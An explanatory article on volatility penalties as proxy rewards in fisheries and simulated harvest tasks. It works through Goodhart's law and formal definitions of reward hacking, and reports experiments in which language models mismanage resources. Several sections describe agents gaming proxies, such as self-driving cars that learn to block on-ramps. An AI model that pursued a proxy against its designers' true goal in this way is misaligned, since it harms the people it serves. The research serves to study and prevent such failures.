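# Rewards that penalise volatility in resource management, and how they distort the objective

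## What is a volatility penalty, and when is it a bad proxy?

A volatility penalty is a term in an agent's reward that subtracts points for change over time. Designers add such terms to programs that set fishing quotas, balance electrical loads or hold the level in a tank, usually because steadiness tends to go along with something they want more, such as a catch that lasts, a low bill or a safe plant. But steadiness doesn't always serve that aim, and when it doesn't, an agent may score well while doing the job badly.

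In a fishery with a single manager, the manager is the agent, meaning whoever or whatever chooses the actions. The agent could be a person, a formula or a trained program. Each year it observes the stock, the amount of fish present, and chooses an action, the number of tonnes to take. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the observation, such as "take a fifth of the stock" or "take 20 tonnes whatever the stock". At the end of the year the agent receives a number called the reward. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its policy by trial and error to increase its total reward over the years.

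The true objective is what the designer wants from the fishery, say a high catch for decades. Nobody can measure that at the end of one season, so the designer gives the agent a proxy reward, a quantity that can be measured by then.

### The penalties as formulas

Let s(t) be the stock in year t, a(t) the catch that year, and w the weight of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward. Without a penalty, the reward might be just a(t). Designers commonly subtract one of the following penalties.

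- Change in the action: w × |a(t) − a(t−1)|. The term is zero when this year's catch equals last year's.
- Change in the system's state: w × |s(t) − s(t−1)|. The term is zero when the stock stands still, however much the catch moves.
- Distance from a running mean: w × |a(t) − m(t)|, where m(t) is the average catch over, for example, the previous five years.
- Distance from a setpoint: w × |s(t) − s*|, where s* is a fixed target for the stock. This is a setpoint penalty rather than a volatility penalty, since a stock that sits motionless at the wrong level pays every year.
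- Variance of the reward: w × Var(r), subtracted from the average reward r over a whole run, so that the spread of good and bad years counts against the agent.

Small differences in the formula change what the agent has reason to do. Suppose the catch has to fall permanently by 10 tonnes. If the penalty is w times the change in catch from the previous year, a single cut incurs a penalty of 10w. If it is w times the difference from the mean of the previous five years, the same cut incurs 10w in the first year, then 8w, 6w, 4w and 2w as the mean catches up, for a total of 30w. Many designers also square the difference. When the penalty is on year-to-year change, one cut of 10 tonnes then incurs 100w, while five cuts of 2 tonnes incur 20w in total, although both would incur 10w under the absolute value. Squaring therefore gives the agent a reason to adapt slowly, even when the stock needs a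 fast response.

The choice of variable matters more, because the penalty only shifts the variation caused by weather between the catch and the stock. Suppose poor and good years alternate, and the stock grows by 15 tonnes in poor years and 25 tonnes in good ones. An agent that takes 20 tonnes every year has a steady catch, but the stock falls by 5 tonnes in poor years and rises by 5 in good ones. An agent that takes exactly what grew keeps the stock steady, but its catch changes by 10 tonnes every year. A penalty on variation in the catch therefore favours the fixed harvest, while a penalty on variation in the stock favours the variable one.

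Designers have decent reasons to penalise volatility. Valves, pumps and generators wear out faster when a controller keeps moving them. Processing plants hire staff and boats take on crew for the catch they expect, so a larger or smaller catch costs them money. A human supervisor can more easily spot a fault in a system that behaves much the same from day to day. Engineers also fear oscillation, because a controller that reacts strongly to a late or noisy reading overshoots, then overshoots again when it corrects itself. For wear and planning, steadiness has value in itself, and a penalty of the right size measures a real cost. In other cases, steadiness is only a sign that something else is in order, and rewarding it is riskier.

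### Goodhart's law

This risk is known as Goodhart's law, a term from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by measures of the money supply because those measures had moved reliably with incomes and prices, but the relationship then weakened. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, writing that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it as a means of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography lists the paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law.

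Goodhart's law can apply even when the original correlation is real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales in one year might well predict births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation depended on how people behaved when nobody was using ring sales to control births. The same problem could arise in fisheries. Managers with a healthy stock seldom need to cut the catch, so steady catches and healthy stocks may appear together in the data, but holding the catch steady will not necessarily keep a stock healthy.

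Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimizing a measure can fail to serve the goal behind it. In the regressional variant, selecting the highest scores on an imperfect measure also selects cases where the error happened to be large. In the extremal variant, optimizing the measure moves the system into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the intervention breaks that relationship. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals exploits the measure.

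*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional variant with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. It treats this variant as the easiest to beat, because a statistician can discount high scores in advance, and the extremal variant as harder to foresee, because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. Even plain measurement error can do serious damage, though, depending on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error. The effect is weak when the error follows a normal distribution. When very large errors are common enough, with a thicker tail than the goal's, measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so picking a higher score tends to mean picking a worse outcome.

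The obvious worry with a penalty on change in the catch is the causal route, because the agent sets the catch directly and can bring |a(t) − a(t−1)| to zero without doing anything for the fish. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who alters the grades. If a designer has given a separate agent the incentive to do it, they would class the case as adversarial and call it a "cobra effect", after the story of the colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. The agent doesn't need to be malicious, only to respond to the reward. The extremal variant matters too, because perfect steadiness is an extreme value. Few real fisheries have taken exactly the same catch for thirty years, so there is little past data on what happens to one that does.

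### When a bad result counts as reward hacking

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to state the problem precisely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, begin with pairs of reward functions. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its total under another. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

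J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no reversal occurs. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two rooms clean.

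Leaving out the kitchen is harmless only because the robot chooses from a few fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can choose from all policies, including randomised ones, a pair of rewards is hackable unless both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same score. Their proof covers rewards that depend on the current state and action, which includes a penalty on changes in the catch if the state records last year's catch. Nearly every volatility penalty therefore forms a hackable pair with the true objective, unless the designer has the true objective exactly right.

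The theorem is strong, but it is of little use for diagnosis. If almost everything is hackable, the label does not help a designer decide which penalties to worry about, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a more selective two-part test. It starts from a reference policy, which they call the base policy, such as the way human operators already behave.

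1. The proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the reference policy. A reward with no such correlation was never a reasonable proxy.
2. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does, or J(π, R) < J(π_base, R), where R is the true reward.

They illustrate this with a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy reward is average speed. Under ordinary driving the two go together. Trained on average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let the motorway run freely while the cars on the ramp stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the reference policy to about −57,380. (Laidlaw and colleagues also found that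 training the agent to stay close to the reference policy prevented the collapse.)

The threshold sensibly does not count every mediocre result as hacking. A harvest policy that falls short of the best possible catch but still beats the old manager's is not hacking. However, the verdict depends on the reference policy, and if that policy is bad enough, the comparison will never reveal a fault in the agent.

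### How hard the agent optimises

Optimising a proxy harder can also raise the true reward at first and then lower it. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often this happens. They generated small artificial environments (grids, trees, random networks of states), drew pairs of random reward functions, and blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies at varying distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, which yielded 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell.

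They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible policies then form a many-sided solid, and each reward function is a direction in that space. An agent that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward, as long as the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the agent reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, which still increases proxy reward but may reduce true reward. Each further face changes the agent's direction again, so the risk of losing true reward grows with optimisation and is lower when the angle is small.

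One remedy is to stop optimising early. Given an upper bound on the angle, Karwowski and colleagues could compute a stopping point that prevented the decline in every experiment, but stopping there lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% figure shouldn't be applied to fisheries, because the rewards were random rather than volatility penalties and the count includes any decline from the peak, however slight. An agent can pass its peak and still do better than the reference policy, which would not be reward hacking in Laidlaw's sense.

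### Four cases to keep apart

An agent may produce a steady but disappointing catch even when nothing is wrong with its reward. Four situations can produce that result, and only two of them are faults of the proxy. To tell them apart, suppose that each tonne of change in the catch from one year to the next harms the fleet and the processing plant as much as losing half a tonne of fish. The true objective is the mean catch minus 0.5 times the mean yearly change, which is the score at w = 0.5.

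| Policy | Mean catch (tonnes) | Mean yearly change (tonnes) | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 2 | Score at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 20 | 8 | 16 | 4 | −20 |
| Damped | 18 | 2 | 17 | 14 | 8 |
| Constant | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Badly trained | 11 | 6 | 8 | −1 | −19 |

At w = 0.5, the damped policy scores higher than the flexible policy, even though it catches 2 tonnes less. The smaller changes are worth more than the lost fish, so the lower catch is not a distortion, though it might look like one to someone who considered only tonnage.

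A penalty weight that is too high or too low can lead the agent to the wrong policy. At w = 5, the constant policy earns the highest penalised reward, but its true objective is only 12, compared with 16 for the flexible policy. This is reward hacking in Laidlaw's sense if the flexible policy is the reference and the penalised reward correlates with the true objective under it. The weight doesn't have to be exact, because the agent picks the damped policy, which is the right one, for any w between one third and 3. At w = 2, the penalised reward wrongly ranks the constant policy above the flexible one, which makes the penalised reward and the true objective a hackable pair in Skalse's sense, but the agent still picks the damped policy. Below one third, it picks the flexible policy, and the fleet pays for changes that aren't worth making. Without an estimate of what a tonne of change costs,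 nobody can tell a wrong weight from a trade-off worth accepting.

The penalty can also be on the wrong variable. Suppose the designer wants a safe stock but penalises changes in the catch. An agent could take 18 tonnes every year from a shrinking stock by sending out more boats. The penalty is zero every year until the fish run out, whatever the weight w. Raising w makes matters worse, because it increases the penalty on policies that cut the catch in time to protect the stock. The designer has to measure something else, most obviously the stock.

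The badly trained policy in the table has a low catch and large swings. At w = 0.5 its proxy reward is 8, against 17 for the damped policy, so it does badly on the proxy as well as on the true objective. Read literally, Laidlaw's threshold would count this as hacking too, because the agent was trained on the proxy and fell below the reference policy. It seems better to also require that the agent's proxy reward be higher than the reference policy's. If it isn't, the agent has failed to learn, and the designer should check the training before changing the penalty.

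## What does a penalty on unsteady harvests do in a simple resource task?

The catches in the table above were made up. A potato field with a published growth formula gives firmer numbers, because anyone can follow the stock, harvest and penalty from step to step. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) uses this field as one of several tests for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The model plays an agent that lives off the field. At each step it reads how many potatoes are growing and replies with a whole number of potatoes to harvest. Whatever it leaves in the ground then regrows.

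### The field and the penalty

If s is the stock and h the harvest, the stock at the next step is

min(20, (s − h + 1)^1.1).

The field holds at most 20 potatoes, and a well-stocked field grows faster than a depleted one. An agent that leaves 5 potatoes finds 7.2 at the next step, a gain of 2.2. One that leaves 14 finds 19.7, a gain of 5.7.

Each potato harvested earns a point. The volatility penalty is

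0.5 × max(0, |h − m| − 1),

where m is the average of all harvests so far, including the current one. Subtracting 1 creates a deadband, a range of deviation within which the agent pays nothing. Suppose the agent takes 5 potatoes and then 2. The average is now 3.5 and the second harvest deviates from it by 1.5, which is half a unit beyond the deadband. At a penalty weight of 0.5 that half unit costs a quarter of a point. (*BioBlue* describes its instability measure as a variance, but the values it prints are absolute deviations less one, as in the formula.)

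Outside the deadband, each extra potato above the average earns one point but adds about half a point of penalty, for a net gain of about half a point. Each potato cut below the average loses one point and adds about half a point of penalty, for a net loss of about one and a half points. At this weight, the penalty can't turn an increase into an immediate loss; the weight would have to exceed 1.

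The prompt describes most of this in words. It includes an instruction to keep consumption "free of large variations" and a warning that potatoes will stop growing if the agent eats them all. The warning doesn't quite match the formula, which gives (0 + 1)^1.1 = 1 when no potatoes are left, so seven steps without a harvest would refill the field. The prompt therefore gives the model more reason for caution than the simulation does.

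### Steady plans and better ones

The runs appear to start with 10 potatoes. In one published run, a first harvest of 5 leaves a stock of 7.177, which matches the formula's result for a starting stock of 10. Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not publish the totals below, but they follow from the two formulas, and readers can recompute them in a spreadsheet. The totals leave out a final harvest in which the agent takes everything at step 100 because no later step remains.

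The simplest steady plan is to take 2 potatoes at every step, which yields 200 over 100 steps and incurs no penalty. An agent can't take any larger whole number at every step from the start. If it takes 3 each time, the stock shrinks slowly at first and then quickly, and by the eleventh step fewer than 3 potatoes remain.

The agent scores much higher if it waits before harvesting. If it takes nothing for two steps, the stock rises from 10 to 14.0 and then to 19.6. It can then take 5 at every step while the field stays full or nearly so, which yields 490. The two idle steps pull the average down, so the first few harvests of 5 lie well above it. Together they add 6.3 units of instability, a penalty of about 3.1 points at the weight of 0.5. Taking 2 at every step would score higher than this plan only if the penalty weight rose above about 46.

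Those aren't the only plans open to the agent, though, and the comparison changes when others join it.

| Plan | Potatoes in 100 steps | Units of instability | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at every step | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 once, 3 five times, then 4 | 393 | 0 | 393 | 393 |
| 0 twice, then 5 | 490 | 6.3 | 487 | 176 |
| 0 twice, then 5 and 6 in turn | 539 | 9.4 | 534 | 70 |

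The second plan raises the harvest gradually and never moves more than 1 away from the running average, so it incurs no penalty at any weight. It beats taking 2 at every step whatever the weight, and it beats both of the idle-start plans once the weight passes about 16. An agent that planned well would therefore never settle on 2 potatoes a step in this task. With a very large weight, it would raise its harvest slowly to 4, which yields 146 fewer potatoes than the last plan. That is still a bad distortion, but the deadband makes it much milder than the figure of 46 alone suggests.

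The last plan yields more than a constant harvest of 5 because it gets closer to the field's limit. A full field regrows completely after a harvest of up to 5.77, but harvests must be whole numbers, so the agent switches between 5 and 6. Once the average has settled near 5.5, both numbers are within 1 of it, so the deadband exempts the switching from the penalty. Without the deadband, the penalty would apply at every step.

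If the agent could harvest fractions, it could also hold the stock at exactly 10 by taking 2.89 each time. Neither the harvest nor the stock would change, so every volatility penalty would be zero, but the yield would be half of the attainable 5.77. The fuller field that yields 5.77 can be held just as steady, so the penalties don't distinguish between the two. Only the harvest term in the reward favours the fuller field, and reaching it requires a period of change.

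The larger the harvest the agent is aiming for, the longer it has to wait. It can take 3 indefinitely once the stock is above about 10.4, 4 once it is above about 14, and 5 once it is above about 17.5. *Resource Extraction from a Stochastic Population with Harvesting Quotas* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a more general model, where the population fluctuates at random and the agent can't harvest faster than some maximum rate. The agent gets the highest long-run yield by waiting until the population reaches a threshold before it harvests. The threshold rises with the maximum rate, because an agent that can remove the surplus quickly can wait longer. Under this rule the agent switches between not harvesting and harvesting, and a penalty on changes in the harvest directly penalises those switches.

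The penalty is also larger when an agent changes its harvest late. Take an agent that harvests 2 for four steps, by which time the field is nearly full, and 5 from then on. The switch incurs 4.2 units of instability, and the penalty weight would have to reach about 68 to make it unprofitable. If the agent harvests 2 for fifty steps before changing to 5, the average hardly moves, and the harvests of 5 stay outside the deadband until the end of the run. The switch now incurs 53 units of instability and gains 150 potatoes, so a weight of about 2.8 makes it unprofitable. Late switches are penalised more because the average covers the whole run. With an average over the previous five steps, a late switch would incur no more instability than an early one.

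### After half the stock disappears

Suppose the agent has followed the plan of two idle steps and then harvests of 5 for the first fifty steps, and disease then destroys half of the full stock, leaving 10 potatoes. *BioBlue* does not include such shocks, and these figures are also calculated from its formulas.

If the agent keeps taking 5, the stock falls to 7.2, then to 3.6, and the third harvest empties the field. If it takes nothing for two steps, the stock recovers to 19.6 and the agent can take 5 again. The volatility measure assigns about 7.3 units of instability to the two idle steps and zero to the first two harvests on the way to collapse. Over those two steps alone, the penalty wrongly ranks the plan that empties the field above the one that lets it recover.

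Over a longer run of fifty steps, the ranking reverses. An agent that keeps harvesting gets about 13 potatoes and then, if the prompt's warning is accurate and the field stays dead, nothing more. The agent that pauses gets 240 and pulls ahead at the fifth step. The agent that caused the collapse also incurs a larger penalty. Its harvest stays at zero for 47 steps, far below the running average of nearly 5, which adds more than 110 units of instability, compared with 7.3 for the pause. A larger penalty weight therefore gives a far-sighted agent even more reason to pause.

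An agent that plans four steps ahead or fewer would choose the collapse in this comparison even with no penalty, because 13 potatoes now are more than 10 by step four. At the weight of 0.5, an agent that counts only the current step would take all 10 potatoes, since each extra potato is worth more than the penalty on it. Above a weight of about 1, it would stay closer to its old average, which still destroys the field, but more slowly. So for a single shock, how far ahead the agent plans matters much more than the penalty.

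Harvesting that ignores the future can also be perfectly steady. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a fishery in which an agent maximises each period's profit and ignores the effect on the fish. In every period it tries to take the largest catch the simulation allows, which is 50% above the maximum sustainable yield. As with the constant 18 tonnes from a shrinking stock, the volatility penalty would be zero until the fish ran short. The survey uses this agent to reproduce the textbook collapse and compares it with a planner that calculates the value of each stock level in advance.

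A far-sighted agent does change how it prepares for recurring shocks. Suppose the field loses half its stock every ten steps. Three ways of responding give these results once the running average has settled.

| Response after each halving | Potatoes per 10 steps | Units of instability per 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 twice, then 5 | 40 | 6 |
| 2 three times, then 4 | 34 | 1.2 |
| 2 once, then 3 | 29 | 0 |

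At the penalty weight of 0.5, the first response scores highest. Above about 1.25, the second does. Above about 4.2, the agent scores highest by staying near 3 potatoes and giving up more than a quarter of its food. None of these responses destroys the field. The agent foresees the losses and harvests so little in good times that it never has to make a large cut.

The same penalty weight does less damage when shocks are rarer. With a halving every fifty steps, the agent is penalised for a full pause only once in fifty steps and harvests 5 potatoes on most of the other steps. The weight must then reach about 9 before the second response scores higher than the first. A designer who sets the weight in a simulation with few shocks could get a sensible agent there but an overcautious one in a field with frequent disease, unless the penalty exempts emergency cuts.

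### How two language models handled the field

Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave the task to two inexpensive models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, for 10 runs of 100 steps. After each action, the model received the points for its harvest and the penalty for instability as separate numbers. It also had the record of its earlier steps. They prompted it to learn from the results and "optimise for the best rewards".

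Neither model found the steady, high harvest that the field could support. GPT-4o mini tended to start sensibly by letting the stock grow to its maximum, but then harvested too little. In one published run, it opened with harvests of 5, 2, 3, 2 and 1. By step 34 it was repeating a cycle of 2, 3 and 4, which continued at step 100 with the field full at 20 potatoes. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest more than the field could replace, which reduced later yields. *BioBlue* includes a step-by-step table for the underharvesting but not for the overharvesting.

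The results of the published run don't support blaming the penalty for GPT-4o mini's cycle of small harvests. At step 96, its average harvest was about 2.8. Taking 5 potatoes instead of 2 at the next step would have added 3 points and incurred a penalty of about 0.6, and the field would have refilled at once. The cycle doesn't make harvests steadier either, because a constant 3 would have given the same yield with no variation. Of the four cases set out earlier, it most resembles the badly trained policy.

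The rewards are displayed separately, and the prompt doesn't state that a unit of penalty and a potato are worth the same, so a model might reasonably give the request for steadiness more importance than the weight of 0.5 implies. A run without that request would help show whether this happens, but *BioBlue* has only one version of the sustainability prompt. But even a model that gave steadiness a great deal of importance would have little reason to go round in a cycle.

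Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not regard the failures as specification gaming, their term for reward hacking, because the action with the best reward was also the action they wanted. The table of plans for the potato field supports this view, since the plans with higher yields also get higher scores at the weight of 0.5. The experiment is therefore evidence of how two models failed at a task with a reasonable reward, rather than of a volatility penalty causing an agent to act badly.

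*BioBlue* grew out of an earlier set of tests in which agents move around a grid. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) claims that specification gaming should be impossible in those earlier tests because the scoring has several dimensions and gives diminishing returns. That argument doesn't apply to the grid's sustainability task, which scores only food. More generally, scoring on several dimensions can't guarantee safety, because the penalty weight can still be wrong.

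It is hard to say how often the models failed, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no aggregate scores. They present their tables as illustrations of types of failure rather than as a comparison of the two models. Looking at single runs is reasonable because failures began at different steps. An average over runs would blur when each began, and a cycle like 2, 3, 4 would average out to a flat line at 3. But examples picked to show failures can't establish a failure rate. Readers can count failures in the published raw logs, though ten runs per model would give only a rough estimate.

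### One target and two targets

The other *BioBlue* tasks help narrow down what the models found difficult. In the homeostasis task, named after the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within limits, the model has to keep a quantity near a target of 100. Random changes push the quantity up or down, and the model can add to it by consuming something but can't reduce it. When the quantity is too high, the model should consume nothing and wait. The task penalises the model only when the quantity is outside a set range around the target. Both models rarely failed at this task.

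The results were much worse with two such targets. The two quantities were independent, so a model could have solved the task by doing the single-target task twice. Instead, both models often pushed one quantity far past its target, sometimes while neglecting the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved correctly for about forty steps, then kept consuming for the second target even though that quantity was already too high, at one point by 232. In another run, it raised its consumption by 5 at almost every step. By the end it was consuming 325 units at a time and had overshot a target of 100 by nearly 11,000.

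In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku made only harvests of 0 and 7, although smaller corrections were available. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may have trouble doing nothing while an excess corrects itself over time. Both models did wait when they had only one target, so they weren't completely incapable of it.

A setpoint penalty is supposed to remove the incentive for extreme consumption by lowering the score for every unit beyond the target. In the run that ended 11,000 over the target, the penalty did lower the score, but the model consumed more anyway. A better target or penalty weight would therefore not obviously have fixed the problem.

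The last task has two goods with no upper target and a limit of 10 units per step. Each additional unit of a good brings a smaller reward, so an even split is best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began close to even, but at step 11 it put all 10 units into the first good and kept doing so. It finished with 1,076 of one good and 154 of the other. Adding a sentence explaining the benefit of balance to the prompt improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with 1,105 against 125. With the same hint, Claude drifted only slightly, to 659 against 571.

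Across these tasks the models often did well at first. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations for the later failures but tested none of them. A model may continue the pattern of its recent answers instead of responding to the current state, which might account for part of the runaway consumption. It may fall back on a habit of maximising whatever it can. It may have learned in training to add up separate rewards, which can make it look sensible to pursue one and drop the rest. Long repetitive runs may also disturb its internal state. The first explanation seems the most natural for the cycle in the potato field, but it needs a test, such as hiding the earlier actions and checking whether the cycle stops.

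### Newer models in related tasks

Both models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of *BioBlue* on models from 2026. Several recent experiments put newer models in charge of a renewable resource. Unlike in the potato field, several agents share the resource, so one agent's restraint may only leave more for the others.

Many of them use GovSim, a simulated fishery that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Five agents fish from a lake that holds 100 tonnes. After each month's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit, so the group can take 50 tonnes a month from a full lake indefinitely. The task is not hard to learn by trial and error. In *Kant-Q* (2026), a simple learning program that keeps a table of the value of each catch at each stock level found the sustainable catch. The lake survived all 12 months and each agent received 120 tonnes, the most that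 sustainable fishing allows. However, the program learned a single action for all five agents, which removes the incentive to take more than the others.

Language models acting separately do less well. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the task where each agent needs 7 tonnes a month to stay in the game. The five agents together need 35 tonnes, well below the 50 that a full lake can supply, but only 52.5% of runs lasted 12 months without an agent starving. That share fell to 5% when the lake's capacity shrank until total supply only just matched total need. In the harshest version, where fishing alone could not support all five agents, at least one agent starved in every run.

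Letting the agents write and vote on their own rules raised survival in the abundant version to 75%, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. Doing so made little or no difference when fish were scarce. Because each agent needs the same amount every month regardless of the lake's state, the pressure in these runs resembles that of a steady harvest. A group that takes only what it needs does fine when the lake's capacity is 100 but runs the lake down when the capacity is 65, unless it has saved some of the earlier surplus.

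In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) told agents to keep their own electricity supply going, which comes closer to the question of steadiness. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) shared an energy reserve that regrows fastest when half full. Each agent could draw from the reserve, cut its demand, store energy privately or contribute energy to the reserve. The researchers warned the agents that heavy use would reduce future capacity, but didn't tell them to protect the reserve or how long the run would last.

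Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand constant and changed only the speed of regrowth. They measured the shortfall as how far the reserve fell, on average, below half full. When regrowth could match demand, the shortfall was zero or almost zero for all three models. When demand was 20% above the fastest possible regrowth, the shortfall averaged 39% for the GPT model, 46% for the Gemini model and 58% for the Grok model. The reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. Agents got most of the energy they wanted during the first 12 of the 24 rounds, but the last 12 accounted for at least 93% of the electricity they had to buy from the grid.

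The collapse was avoidable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated how self-interested agents would act if they planned ahead but gave each round slightly less weight than the one before. With a factor of 0.95 per round, such agents preserve the reserve, but at 0.90 they drain it about as badly as the language models did. Because the discount compounds, service twenty rounds ahead counts for 36% of service today at 0.95 and only 12% at 0.90. In the halved potato field, too, the length of the agent's horizon determined whether the result was a pause or a collapse. The match at 0.90 doesn't show that the models discount the future at that rate, since poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth could produce the same decline.

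Greater reasoning effort cut the Gemini model's shortfall from 46% to 10% but hardly changed the other two models' results. The kind of reasoning also seems to matter. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of prompting identical agents that could not communicate. In the first, each agent predicted what the others would do and responded to that. In the second, each agent worked out a division of the task from what all the agents could see. The second method raised the total gain in GovSim from 207 to 400 without any training, which suggests that the lower figure reflects poor coordination more than a fixed limit of the model.

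In a similar task in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), human groups harvesting apples usually finished with some left, whether or not they could talk to each other. Groups of language models tended to exhaust the supply before step 250. The researchers tested only people in a longer version with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth.

None of these experiments penalises an agent for changing its harvest, so they can't show what a volatility penalty would do to a newer model. They do suggest that GPT-4o mini's overly cautious harvests are unusual, since most of the recent failures involve overharvesting, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did. A penalty on sudden increases might even help a model that overharvests. A penalty on cuts would be more dangerous, since the models in the energy task already waited too long to reduce their demand. A fair test would run the same models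 on the potato field with several penalty weights, including zero, and with occasional losses of stock.

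## Why can steady catches make a stock more likely to collapse?

In the halved potato field, an agent that kept taking its usual harvest emptied the field at the third step. In a fishery, the same mistake can take more than ten years to show, and the catch can stay perfectly steady for nearly all of that time.

### Two harvests with the same yield

Suppose a fish stock of N tonnes grows by 0.5N(1 − N/100) each year. Growth is low when few fish are left to breed and when the stock is near 100 tonnes, the most the water can support. It peaks at 12.5 tonnes a year when the stock is 50 tonnes. One manager takes a constant quota of 12 tonnes a year. Another takes 20% of the stock present at the start of each year. A stock of 60 tonnes grows by 12 tonnes a year, and 20% of 60 is also 12, so both fisheries can settle at 60 tonnes with the same yield.

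The quota and the proportional harvest behave differently when something pushes the stock away from 60. Growth equals the quota where 0.5N(1 − N/100) = 12, which has two solutions, 60 and 40. Between them the stock grows by more than 12 tonnes a year and climbs back to 60. Below 40 it grows by less than 12, so the quota shrinks it, which slows its growth further. The stock could stay at exactly 40, but any loss would start a decline to collapse, so 40 is an unstable equilibrium. The proportional harvest has no such point because its catch falls with the stock, and growth exceeds the catch at every stock between 0 and 60.

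Now suppose disease cuts both stocks to 35 tonnes and neither manager changes the rule.

| Year after the loss | Stock, constant quota | Catch, constant quota | Stock, 20% harvest | Catch, 20% harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 12 | 35.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 31.8 | 12 | 50.1 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 23.3 | 12 | 58.0 | 11.6 |
| 13 | 11.0 | 12 | 59.3 | 11.9 |
| 14 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 59.5 | 11.9 |

Under the quota, the stock loses only about 0.6 tonnes in the first year, which a fish survey could easily miss. The fleet lands its full 12 tonnes a year for thirteen years, then catches the last of the fish. A penalty on changes in the catch would be zero for all thirteen years. The proportional harvest saves the stock, but the fleet's catch drops by more than 40% at once and takes five years to get back to 10 tonnes. Over fifteen years the quota lands slightly more fish, about 162 tonnes against 158. Training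 an agent on runs of that length would therefore not favour the rule that keeps the fishery alive, and a volatility penalty during the first thirteen years would push the agent further towards the quota.

A constant quota isn't always this dangerous. The danger depends on how close the quota comes to the maximum growth of 12.5.

| Yield per year | Rule | Stock settles at | Stock collapses below | Share of a small deviation that disappears each year |
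|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Constant quota | 80 | 20 | 30% |
| 8 | 10% of the stock | 80 | no such point | 40% |
| 12 | Constant quota | 60 | 40 | 10% |
| 12 | 20% of the stock | 60 | no such point | 30% |
| 12.4 | Constant quota | 54.5 | 45.5 | 4.5% |
| 12.4 | 22.8% of the stock | 54.5 | no such point | 27% |

A manager who sets the quota at 8 tonnes instead of 12 can keep the catch constant even if the stock falls by more than half. Raising the quota from 12 to 12.4 tonnes increases the yield by about 3% but removes more than half of the safety margin.

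The last column illustrates a result of the ecologists John Beddington and Robert May, who in 1977 used simple growth models of this type to study harvesting in randomly fluctuating environments. According to *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks*, they noted that a stock takes longer to return to equilibrium after a disturbance as the harvest approaches the maximum sustainable yield. Random disturbances can then keep even an inherently stable stock fluctuating for long periods. In the table, recovery slows moderately under proportional harvesting and almost stops under a constant quota.

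Slow recovery lets the effects of bad years pile up. If random weather changes the stock each year with a standard deviation of about 5 tonnes, the stock has a standard deviation of about 7 tonnes under the 20% harvest and roughly 11.5 under the quota of 12. The catch under the 20% harvest has a standard deviation of about 1.4 tonnes. These figures treat the growth curve as a straight line near 60, which makes the quota look safer than it is, because the stock's tendency to return to 60 weakens as it approaches 40.

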